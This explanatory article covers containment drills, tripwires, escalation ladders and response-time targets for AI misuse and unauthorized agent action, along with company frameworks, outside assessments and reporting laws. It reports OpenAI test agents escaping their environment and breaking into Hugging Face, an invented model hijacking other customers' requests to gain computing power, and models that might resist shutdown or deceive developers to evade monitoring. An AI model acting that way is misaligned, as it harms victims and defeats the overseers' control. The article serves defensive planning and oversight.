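# Containment drills for biological, cyber and physical misuse of AI: tripwires, escalation ladders and response-time targets

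## What a containment drill tests

A containment drill rehearses the response to an AI system that is doing harm or helping someone do it. It tests whether a warning signal fires, whether the right people decide in time, and whether the harmful activity then stops. Hospitals, fire services and nuclear plants have run comparable exercises for decades. AI companies began writing drills into their safety policies in 2023. They worried that language models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that AI agents (programs built on such models that take actions by themselves, such as running code) could do damage nobody had asked for.

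### One incident by the clock

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells online access to its language model. At two in the morning, a customer connects the model to hacking tools and directs it to attack a hospital supplier's network.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:00 | The model sends its first probes to the supplier's machines |
| 08:00 | An automatic monitor raises an alert, because the account has tried passwords on more than 50 outside machines |
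| 08:04 | An analyst opens the alert |
| 08:15 | The analyst concludes that the attack is real and phones the duty manager |
| 08:22 | The duty manager decides to suspend the account |
| 08:25 | An engineer disables the account and its access keys |
| 08:30 | The engineer confirms that the sessions have ended, that the old keys fail and that no second account has taken over the job |

The rule about 50 machines is a tripwire, a condition on live activity that is set in advance and triggers an alert or an automatic stop. Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity to the first alert, and is six hours here. Time to contain runs from the first alert to containment, and is 30 minutes here. Their sum is the total exposure time, 390 minutes.

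Harmful activity is contained only when it has stopped and cannot resume by the same route, so the second clock runs to 08:30, not 08:25. If the customer had kept a spare key and started again at 08:40, the developer would have interrupted the attack without containing it.

The developer in this example could truthfully announce that it contained the attack in 30 minutes, but the total exposure was 390 minutes because the monitor took 360 minutes to fire. Doubling the staff's speed would cut the total to 375 minutes, while halving the monitor's delay would cut it to 210. A rival whose monitor fires after 10 minutes and whose staff then need 60 takes twice as long to contain the attack, but gives the attacker less than a fifth of the time.

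A drill that opens with an organizer handing the analyst an alert measures only how long the response takes after detection. Measuring how long detection takes requires a seeded test, in which someone places a harmless imitation of dangerous activity in the live system and waits to see whether the tripwire fires. The organizers of a seeded test also know exactly when the activity began, because they chose the time. After a real incident, investigators have to reconstruct the start time from logs, and if no tripwire fired, they may not know there is anything to reconstruct.

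The analyst spends the eleven minutes on triage. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI developers, sorts alerts into true positives (real incidents), benign positives (activity that someone approved, such as a security test) and false positives. It favours automatic stops where a human would be too slow, and manual ones where the preset conditions miss something or the decision needs care. It also mentions that defenders sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who it is and how to keep it from getting back in. A drill that scores only speed would mark that decision as a failure.

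### Capability thresholds are a different thing

The AI policy literature often uses "tripwire" in another sense. Karnofsky calls an ability that should trigger extra safeguards a "tripwire capability" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and proposes six in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* applied the word to whole categories of risk. The clearer name is "capability threshold", meaning a level of dangerous ability, found by testing a model, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain such thresholds.

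A model can cross a capability threshold without anyone having been attacked. The developer then has test results to consider and weeks to make a decision about training or release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, aimed in its May 2025 policy to finish testing and deciding within about a month once a model had become notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A tripwire fires in response to something already happening, so response times are best measured in minutes. Rehearsing a pause in training, however often, doesn't show a company whether its monitors work.

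The two connect because a model that crosses a biological threshold needs biological tripwires. O'Brien and colleagues sketch one that is triggered by clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or to design a harmless organism using similar capabilities. The response is an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep access and everyone else returns to the previous model. The harmless-organism trigger is useful for drills because organizers could plant evidence of it without handling anything dangerous.

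"Containment" can also mean something else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses "containment measures" for the security that keeps a model from being stolen or from copying itself out of the company. A developer could have excellent security of this kind and still take six hours to notice the attack on the hospital supplier.

### Misuse and unauthorized agent action

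The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) separates two sources of catastrophe. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In the other, a system acts against the intent of its designers or users even though no one means to misuse it. The everyday form of the second is unauthorized agent action, in which an agent acts outside the scope its operator allowed.

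The invented case could also begin with the developer's own researchers instead of a malicious customer. They give an agent a permitted hacking exercise on an isolated network, but the agent gets out and begins probing the supplier. The end of the timeline barely changes, because someone still has to stop the sessions, revoke the keys and warn the supplier.

A tripwire for misuse monitors what customers ask for and which accounts behave like known attackers. Here, though, the request was innocent and came from a colleague, so the telling signals are in the agent's actions, such as connecting to an address outside the test network or using a password nobody gave it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to log internal use and have staff watch the logs for both harmful use and unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world.

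After misuse, investigators look for the person responsible and that person's other accounts, and may contact the police. When an agent has acted without authorization, banning the user achieves nothing, and investigators have to examine the test setup, the permissions and the model itself. Since the fault may be in the model, every other running copy is suspect too, and the stop may have to be much wider. The model may also resist being stopped. OpenAI warned in its first framework that a model able to copy itself out and survive might adapt to people trying to shut it down.

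Most of the well-documented incidents of 2026 involved agents exceeding their authority during tests. They are good evidence of how fast a company can shut a system down, but weaker evidence of whether its monitors would catch a careful human who splits a plan across accounts and disguises each request.

### What containment can mean

Containment is easiest when the developer runs the model on machines it controls. O'Brien and colleagues list the options in rough order of severity: block particular users, limit how often anyone can use the model, remove or filter capabilities, forbid certain uses, and shut the model down altogether. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before other businesses had come to depend on either. Once customers depend on a model, shutting it down can cause financial losses or deaths, so part of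 the drill is to check that customers such as emergency services can fall back on an older model, ordinary software or people.

Even a developer with full control over a model can't retrieve answers a user has already saved; suspending the account only prevents new ones. O'Brien and colleagues note that once instructions for designing a pathogen reach the user, the potential damage is done. Even a fast human response comes too late for that kind of harm, so the only containment worth drilling is an automatic filter that acts before the text leaves the server. Suspension can still help against a hacking campaign, because the attacker needs the model to keep working.

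Most of these options are unavailable once a model's weights can be downloaded. The weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot suspend that person's account or recall the file. Karnofsky adds that they may also be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because they consider its restrictions largely unenforceable for them, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that a dangerous model might never pass its required safety tests if its weights were released. The same problems arise with a closed model once someone steals its weights.

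Once a model is openly released, other organizations have to contain its misuse. A cloud company can shut down rented machines that run the model, if it knows about them. The target of a cyberattack can disconnect its systems, and a laboratory supplier can refuse an order. A drill therefore has to test those organizations, since the developer can mostly just warn them.

Cutting off a model that controls a physical machine may not stop the machine. Evidence on AI is thin here, and the useful comparisons come from older engineering. O'Brien and colleagues point to nuclear reactors, whose protection systems detect abnormal readings and automatically trigger a safe shutdown, and to lifts, whose failsafes engage when the power fails. In both cases, engineers defined the safe state in advance and designed the machine to enter it. A drone above a crowd and a laboratory robot halfway through heating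 a flask have no such obvious safe state. Containing a machine therefore requires confirming both that the model can no longer send commands and that the machine has come to rest in a condition that hurts nobody.

### From tabletop to unannounced drill

Emergency planners in the United States take their terms from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of FEMA, the federal emergency agency. It divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. NACCHO, the association of US county and city health officials, describes a tabletop exercise as an informal discussion of a simulated scenario among key personnel, useful for assessing plans and procedures. Operations-based exercises also show who is responsible for what and where resources fall short. The full-scale exercise takes more support to run than any other type. According to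 FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, participants may deploy to the scene with equipment and act as if the incident were real.

For AI incidents, the important intermediate format is the functional drill, a timed exercise in which staff operate the real alerting and stopping systems. Each drill format would have exposed a different weakness in the hospital-supplier case.

| Exercise | What staff do | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
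| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through the scenario | Nobody knows who may suspend a paying customer | How long anything takes |
| Seeded test | Work as usual while organizers imitate the attack | The monitor needs six hours to fire | The decision and the cut, if the test ends at the alert |
| Announced functional drill | Use the real systems on an agreed day | A spare key still works after the suspension | Whether anyone responds at night |
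| Unannounced functional drill | Respond to what looks like a real alert | The duty manager does not pick up the phone | Attacks the organizers did not think of |

The unannounced drill is the most informative about people and the riskiest to run. Staff might cut off a genuine customer, or they might dismiss the next real alert as another exercise, so a few insiders need to know about the drill and be able to halt it. An analyst who recognizes the drill and closes the alert as a benign positive within two minutes has triaged it correctly, but the drill then ends before testing the decision to cut off access or the cutoff itself. The organizers need to settle beforehand whether that analyst should carry on as if the attack were real.

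### How drills entered AI safety policies

Drills began as a by-product of promises about capability thresholds. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, developed the underlying idea with outside advisers in early 2023, according to its policy director (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*). Karnofsky later set out the general form, in which a model with capability X must have safeguards Y, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not in place. This form is attractive because people who disagree about when X will arrive can still agree on the commitment. But fulfilling it can require an organization to do things it may never have done, such as stopping a training run or withdrawing a product.

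Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, committing to "document and test internal safety procedures", including pausing training, restricting internal access to models and responding to vulnerabilities in released ones. The policy also included an early form of response-time target, under which Anthropic would fix a newly discovered flaw promptly, for example within half the time it could realistically take for catastrophic harm to occur. Eleven days later, O'Brien and colleagues recommended training operators on both likely and high-consequence events, including behaviour nobody had yet identified.

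OpenAI's December 2023 framework said that safety drills could build "muscle memory" by letting the organization practise default responses to foreseeable emergencies. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, "will call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis". OpenAI's shorter summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was firmer, saying that the Preparedness Team "will conduct regular safety drills". Both versions mention stress-testing against the pressures of OpenAI's own business and culture. Those pressures are worth rehearsing, since someone has to decide between 08:15 and 08:22 whether to cut off a paying customer. But the framework's drill clause sets no scenario, time limit or standard for passing.

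By May 2025 Anthropic was promising exercises to ensure it was ready for incidents, with more specific scenarios as examples: pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and responding to severe jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) or other vulnerabilities in released models. Only the last resembles the hospital-supplier case, and none involves an agent acting without authorization. Both companies have since replaced these texts, OpenAI with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic most recently with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

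## What company plans and laws require

### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, including a plan that sets response-time targets for its staff in future incidents. The targets apply to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to bypass security controls.

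The plan has four elements:

- The monitoring system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity is surfaced.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour of the day or night. Whoever answers the page may end the experiment.
- If the paged safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
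- OpenAI is building infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within "a short period of time".

Under the pause rule, an analyst who needs another hour to be sure has to pause the experiment before investigating further. In late June, by contrast, on-call staff had traced an alert to a hacking evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it. Organizers can easily drill the rule by planting a signal that nobody could resolve in half an hour and checking whether the experiment is still running after 31 minutes.

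A good drill would also test an ambiguity in OpenAI's rule, which doesn't mention benign positives (accurate alerts about authorized activity). An agent that scans a network during an approved hacking evaluation sets off an accurate alert, so under a literal reading of the rule the teams should pause. But tired staff could just as easily reason that someone approved the evaluation and close the alert, as the June responders may have done.

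The two half-hour periods can run one after the other. If a monitor flags something at 08:00, the notification may arrive at 08:30 and the teams may still be undecided at 09:00, when the rule requires them to pause. Severe alerts presumably reach people sooner because they trigger a page, but OpenAI gives no separate time for the page. It also sets no time limit for carrying out the pause or confirming that the agents can't resume by the same route.

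OpenAI also sets no limit on the time between the start of the activity and when a monitor flags it. In the hospital-supplier example, detection took six of the six and a half hours. A company with the same monitor could meet both of OpenAI's targets and still leave the attacker seven hours before anyone began to stop the attack. The staff in the example took 30 minutes from alert to confirmed containment, which is faster than the targets require.

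A complete response-time target also includes the share of cases that must meet it, but OpenAI doesn't give one. It describes the notification time as a goal and the pause as something it expects of its teams. If one notification took 50 minutes, an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI had missed its target or the delay was an acceptable exception.

These procedures cover OpenAI's own training runs, evaluations and internal coding agents, and are designed for unauthorized actions by agents. Different defences apply if a customer directs a model to attack a hospital supplier, including automatic classifiers that try to block dangerous hacking requests before they reach the model. In August, OpenAI was still extending chain-of-thought monitoring, aiming to cover every workload where a model can use tools.

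OpenAI schedules no drills in this plan, but it is adding measures that would serve part of the same purpose. These include what it calls deception-based tripwires, which are decoys meant to expose a misbehaving agent, and automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work. Such a prober is in effect a seeded test that a machine can repeat every day. It can reveal a broken alarm, but not whether the person on call answers the phone or knows how to end the run. OpenAI is also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. Until that tool exists, a functional drill would have to use whatever slower method staff have now.

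eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI had acknowledged that the safety rules governing these procedures were out of date and was rewriting them. The company had meanwhile paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### Who may order a stop

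At OpenAI, the person who answers a severe alert may end the relevant experiment. In August, OpenAI was still planning for its new protocol to "clarify decision rights" for larger decisions, including isolating whole systems, warning outside victims and approving a restart. The protocol will also define severity levels, the response to each and which teams must take part. OpenAI explained that the agents' behaviour hadn't fitted neatly into either the safety or the security category, so responding to it could require several specialist teams.

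OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company responds to safety incidents involving models that customers use. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practice. The governance framework refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which a warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Response teams investigate and contain it, and OpenAI may then review the incident to record what it learned.

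This is a recognizable escalation procedure, but it lacks operational details. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to drills, set deadlines for triage or containment, or specify who may suspend a customer or withdraw a model. The underlying response plan may well cover all of this. The deadlines in the public framework are for reviews and publication. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least every 12 months, decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

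Anthropic and Google DeepMind described their decision-makers in more general terms. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of that year's policies, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and took high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, a governance body such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold.

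Those arrangements suit capability thresholds, but they would not work in the hospital-supplier case, where one duty manager has to decide about one account between 08:15 and 08:22. A company can have an excellent council and still have nobody available with the authority to disable a key. A drill should therefore start by asking the most junior person who might have to act what they believe they may do without permission.

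A company can also drop a promise by rewriting its policy. Anthropic promised readiness exercises in a May 2025 policy that it has since rewritten, so the promise still binds the company only if the current version repeats it. In 2023 OpenAI recommended at least one safety drill a year, but the recommendation doesn't reappear in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of company policies and found commitments that appeared to have weakened without a clear justification. They point out that, without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. OpenAI has promised such a log for its framework.

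### What outside assessors could find

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, graded Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on how well prepared they were for a model that tries to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight used public materials to assess how well each company logs and monitors the internal workings of its systems, whether it stops a system after a series of violations, whether it uses independent auditors and, above all, whether it has a specific containment plan.

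Guidelight's definition of a containment plan requires the company to prepare the plan in advance and activate it on detecting that a model has tried to get around human control. The plan must cover which of the model's permissions the company revokes, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when the company must shut it down completely. Such a plan would give drill organizers most of their script, because they can watch whether staff carry out each item.

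OpenAI reportedly scored highest for its containment plan, with 3 out of 5, followed by Google with 2, xAI with 1, and Anthropic and Meta with 0. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told reporters he was surprised at how little the companies disclose about what they would do in a serious loss-of-control incident. Anthropic's zero stands out because the company talks about safety so much. Guidelight noted that the risk report Anthropic published in August didn't mention restricting a model's deployment.

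A low grade doesn't prove that a company lacks a containment plan, since it may have one it hasn't published. OpenAI told Inc. Russia's sources that it has a procedure for restricting permissions, suspending workloads and shutting a model down completely, and that it has already used it. Google objected that the grades didn't reflect all of its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing AI risk.

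Since Guidelight grades what companies publish, a company with a well-rehearsed secret plan scores the same as a company with no plan. Companies have good reason to keep parts of a plan secret, because publishing the exact conditions that trigger an alert would help someone avoid triggering it. Lily Li, a lawyer who founded the firm Metaverse Law, suggests another reason. If a company publishes a very specific commitment and then fails to keep it, someone could sue it for misleading advertising. But neither concern would prevent a company from disclosing how many unannounced drills it ran last year and how long each took.

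In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published a broader scoring exercise. They rated twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they give supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the scores against the quoted text.

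Anthropic scored highest in the assessment, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between that hypothetical company and the median was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The hypothetical company would have scored 75% there, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could close much of that gap by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

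Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. A drill can't test whether staff followed a rule that they "may consider" pausing, because they could consider it for three days, carry on, and still comply. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Measures against loss of control were particularly thin, with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do.

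Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they commit to in writing, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Scoring also took some judgement. As with Guidelight's grades, an unpublished plan received no credit.

Anthropic ranked first in December and joint last the following August, in two exercises that measured different things. A company can write a comparatively thorough policy on testing models and assigning responsibility without publishing which permissions it would revoke from a misbehaving agent. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy between the two exercises. Guidelight's exercise is more relevant to whether a company can contain an incident, though it concerns models that evade control and barely covers customers who misuse them.

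A third assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), used a panel of reviewers and was similarly negative. No company got more than a C- for existential safety, the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers judged measures such as Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control "entirely inadequate". They objected to relying on monitoring because "detection is not prevention". That objection is fair for a pathogen design but less persuasive for a long hacking campaign, where early detection can prevent most of the harm if somebody acts on it.

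### The legal clocks

The laws set many more deadlines than the company plans do, but those deadlines are for notifying the authorities. NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body and treat incident response as a separate subject.

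| Rule | Triggering event | Clock starts when | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
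| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No fixed starting point | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days | As under the AI Act |
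| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | As above | 5 days | As under the AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | As above | 10 days | As under the AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | As above | 15 days | As under the AI Act |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Relatively major or worse incident at an operator of critical infrastructure | The operator discovers the incident | 1 hour | The sector's regulator and the police |
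| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Relatively major or worse incident at another private network operator | The operator discovers the incident | 4 hours | Provincial cyberspace authority |

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its deadlines apply to the first report, after which developers send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. China's measures, in force since November 2025, cover cybersecurity incidents in general. They apply to AI developers as network operators, so they cover an AI-driven intrusion but do not specifically address a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

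California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. California would probably not require a report of the attack on the hospital supplier. The EU Code could require one within five days if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

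Even when a developer must report an incident, the deadline gives it almost no reason to contain the incident quickly. California allows 15 days, which is about 55 times as long as the entire hospital-supplier incident, including the six hours before anyone noticed it. A developer could let an attack run for a week after discovering it, file its report on day 14 and still meet the deadline, though it might be breaking other laws or its own framework.

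Even a perfect record of timely reports is not evidence of fast detection, because every fixed deadline in the table starts when the company discovers the incident, learns of its model's involvement or makes a determination. If a monitor fires six hours late, the legal deadline moves back six hours too, and a developer that never notices an attack never has to report it. These starting points are still sensible for a reporting rule, since companies can't report what they don't know.

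Reporting an incident can still help other people contain it. Once a user has obtained instructions for a dangerous pathogen, police or health officials may be able to act where the developer no longer can. California's 24-hour notice is therefore worth rehearsing in a drill alongside the technical stop. Staff have to know which authority to call, who can approve the call, and how much evidence they need first. OpenAI promises to send reportable incidents to the authorities "within the required deadlines", after gathering information from its investigation and repair work. A drill could check whether staff can gather that information and still meet the deadline.

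### Whether any law requires a drill

None of the reporting rules in the table requires AI developers to hold drills. The closest requirement in American law is in SB 53, which makes large developers publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Inc. Russia reports that New York's act will impose a similar duty in January. A company could meet this requirement by describing a response plan it has never practised.

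SB 53 may even discourage specific promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that publishes a schedule of quarterly drills and skips one could therefore be fined, and it would face much less risk if it had promised only to maintain appropriate procedures. Li describes the same incentive in advertising law. A legal duty to drill would remove this incentive, because staying silent about drills would no longer be safer than committing to them.

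The rules on outside evaluators don't ensure that anyone tests a company's incident response. California requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor for their incident response. The EU Code goes further and generally expects independent evaluators to test the most capable models, but testing a model's capabilities doesn't show whether the duty manager can be reached during an incident.

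China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to prepare emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents and practise them regularly. This duty applies only to organizations that the authorities have designated as such operators, and it includes no special provisions for misuse of an AI model. Still, it shows that legislators can write a drill requirement in a single clause. In the United States, members of both parties have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. According to Inc. Russia, it would make large developers build and maintain technical means of shutting down their models in an emergency. A functional drill would let staff practise using such a mechanism under pressure.

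The most detailed American guidance is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* groups the practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The preparation stage includes drills, severity scoring and outside auditors, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

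The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should have shutdown policies for failed controls and for monitors that stop working or that someone tampers with, as well as for agents caught misbehaving. Ordinary alerts aren't enough because a monitor that has stopped working can't raise an alarm. In a simple drill, organizers could switch off a monitor on a low-risk run and time how long staff take to notice and stop the agents.

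The agencies also recommend testing controls and monitors with both human and AI attackers, but using AI attackers only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. Before restarting agents after an incident, a company should confirm that its monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes. As The Vanguard USA describes them, these steps amount to a check on containment when commercial pressure to restart is likely to be strongest.

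Human misuse falls largely outside this guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits or human oversight. Actions directed by the operator or an attacker don't count as uninstructed. The National Law Review notes that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material the agent reads. The definition does cover physical machines, since the agencies' examples include an agent that operates actuators without permission. But a company could rehearse every kind of control incident in the document without practising for the customer who attacks the hospital supplier, because that customer's agent is following instructions.

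## How escalation works for biological, cyber and physical hazards

An escalation ladder is the series of steps from the first alert to a full shutdown and a call to outside authorities, with a named decision-maker at each step. In the hospital-supplier case, an analyst, a duty manager and an engineer were enough because the developer only had to disable one account on its own machines. The response would have needed different people if the customer had wanted help with a pathogen or if the model had been driving a delivery robot.

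### The general ladder

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues described a general escalation process with four stages. In the preparation stage, a developer lists the threats it expects, sets its triggers, writes a response plan and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. In the monitoring stage, the developer gathers signals from its own systems, users, outside researchers and the press, and escalates the serious ones. In the execution stage, staff contain the incident and then fix its cause. In the recovery stage, the developer decides whether to restore service, and it reviews what went wrong.

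Containing an incident and fixing its cause are separate jobs. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, disabling their account contains the incident. Fixing the cause means changing the model so that it won't help the next person, which still matters if containment has failed.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented overnight incident. A user has asked a model to develop a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, the copy working on the task intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with its own. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests return unrelated answers, and the share climbs to 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers when 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m., the analysts have worked out that the unrelated answers all concern biology and that they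 are dealing with a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

The 3% limit is weaker than it looks because only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who can rate them. The rest go straight into other software. If the developer measures the 3% against all requests, complaints can reach only 1.5% in the first hour, even if every affected user complains, and the limit would trip only once 30% of answers had gone wrong.

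Developers can combine the framework's five kinds of response.

| Response | Forms it can take | Effect in the hospital-supplier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User restrictions | Block particular users, or admit only approved ones | Blocking stops the known account; approved-only access also stops accounts nobody has spotted |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications | Slows the attack while staff investigate |
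| Capability limits | Filter outputs, reset sessions, shorten the text the model can handle at once, restrict independent action | Makes a long campaign harder to run |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, offer a narrower model, cut off outside tools | Separates the model from the hacking tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to its machines, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Stops the attack along with every legitimate customer's work |

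Restricting access to approved users is the most useful option when nobody knows who the attackers are, because the developer only needs to know which users it trusts and can list them months in advance. Blocking attackers requires identifying them first.

The approved list also protects customers who depend on the model for safety. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write fallback plans into these customers' contracts and to contact them first when a restriction is coming. They say that for some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

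However, every exemption leaves a route for harm. In the overnight scenario, essential customers keep getting corrupted answers after everyone else is cut off. In another invented case, a company considers keeping its approved customers connected during a wave of attacks, but withdraws the model from them too because attackers could hack into their accounts. If a drill never cuts off an essential customer, participants don't practise the hardest version of the decision.

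### Who may stop and who may restart

O'Brien and colleagues describe ways a company could divide authority but don't say which it should choose. One model is the Andon cord, which Toyota introduced so that any worker on a production line could halt it. Amazon's customer-service agents can similarly pull a product from sale after reports of defects. A company also needs a chain of command for when senior people are unreachable.

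Mild responses should be easier to trigger than severe ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for actions such as filtering an output and a high one for shutdown. This limits the damage from false alarms, which otherwise interrupt customers unnecessarily or teach staff to ignore alerts.

Restarting a model requires more people and more evidence than stopping it. The framework sets an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and outsiders would ideally be involved in the testing. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Covid-19 vaccine trials as a possible guide. When a participant fell ill, the investigator told the company, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial, but a restart followed an investigation, a recommendation from the board and a review by regulators.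 AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

Commercial contracts can undermine that order. If a developer has promised customers a certain amount of uptime, every hour of a shutdown adds pressure to restart, so the framework recommends an exception for emergencies. Organizers can easily test this by having someone play an angry customer who quotes the contract.

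For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Coordinated frameworks and playbooks for incident response ranked third among the most cost-effective things to develop. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, as the paper discloses, but the high ranking still suggests that the field had no settled playbook in 2026.

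A ladder for each hazard therefore has to be pieced together from company practice, proposals and older safety engineering.

| Step | Biological | Cyber | Physical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | A filter blocks an answer, or several requests together suggest a weapon | An account or agent attacks outside machines or uses a password nobody gave it | A machine leaves its permitted area, speed or settings, or obeys an unexpected command |
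| First reviewer | A reviewer with biological training | An automatic rule, then the security analyst on call | The machine's own safety controller or the person nearest to it |
| Decision-maker | The safety lead on duty for an account; senior staff for a restriction on all users | The rule for a session; the duty manager for an account | Anyone nearby for one machine; the operator's safety lead for a fleet |
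| Stopping action | Withhold the answer, then suspend the account | End sessions, revoke keys, isolate the network | Emergency stop or safe state, then block remote commands, then suspend the fleet |
| Outside body told | Police, and health authorities if dangerous material may exist | Victims and the national cyber agency | Emergency services and the regulator for that type of machine |
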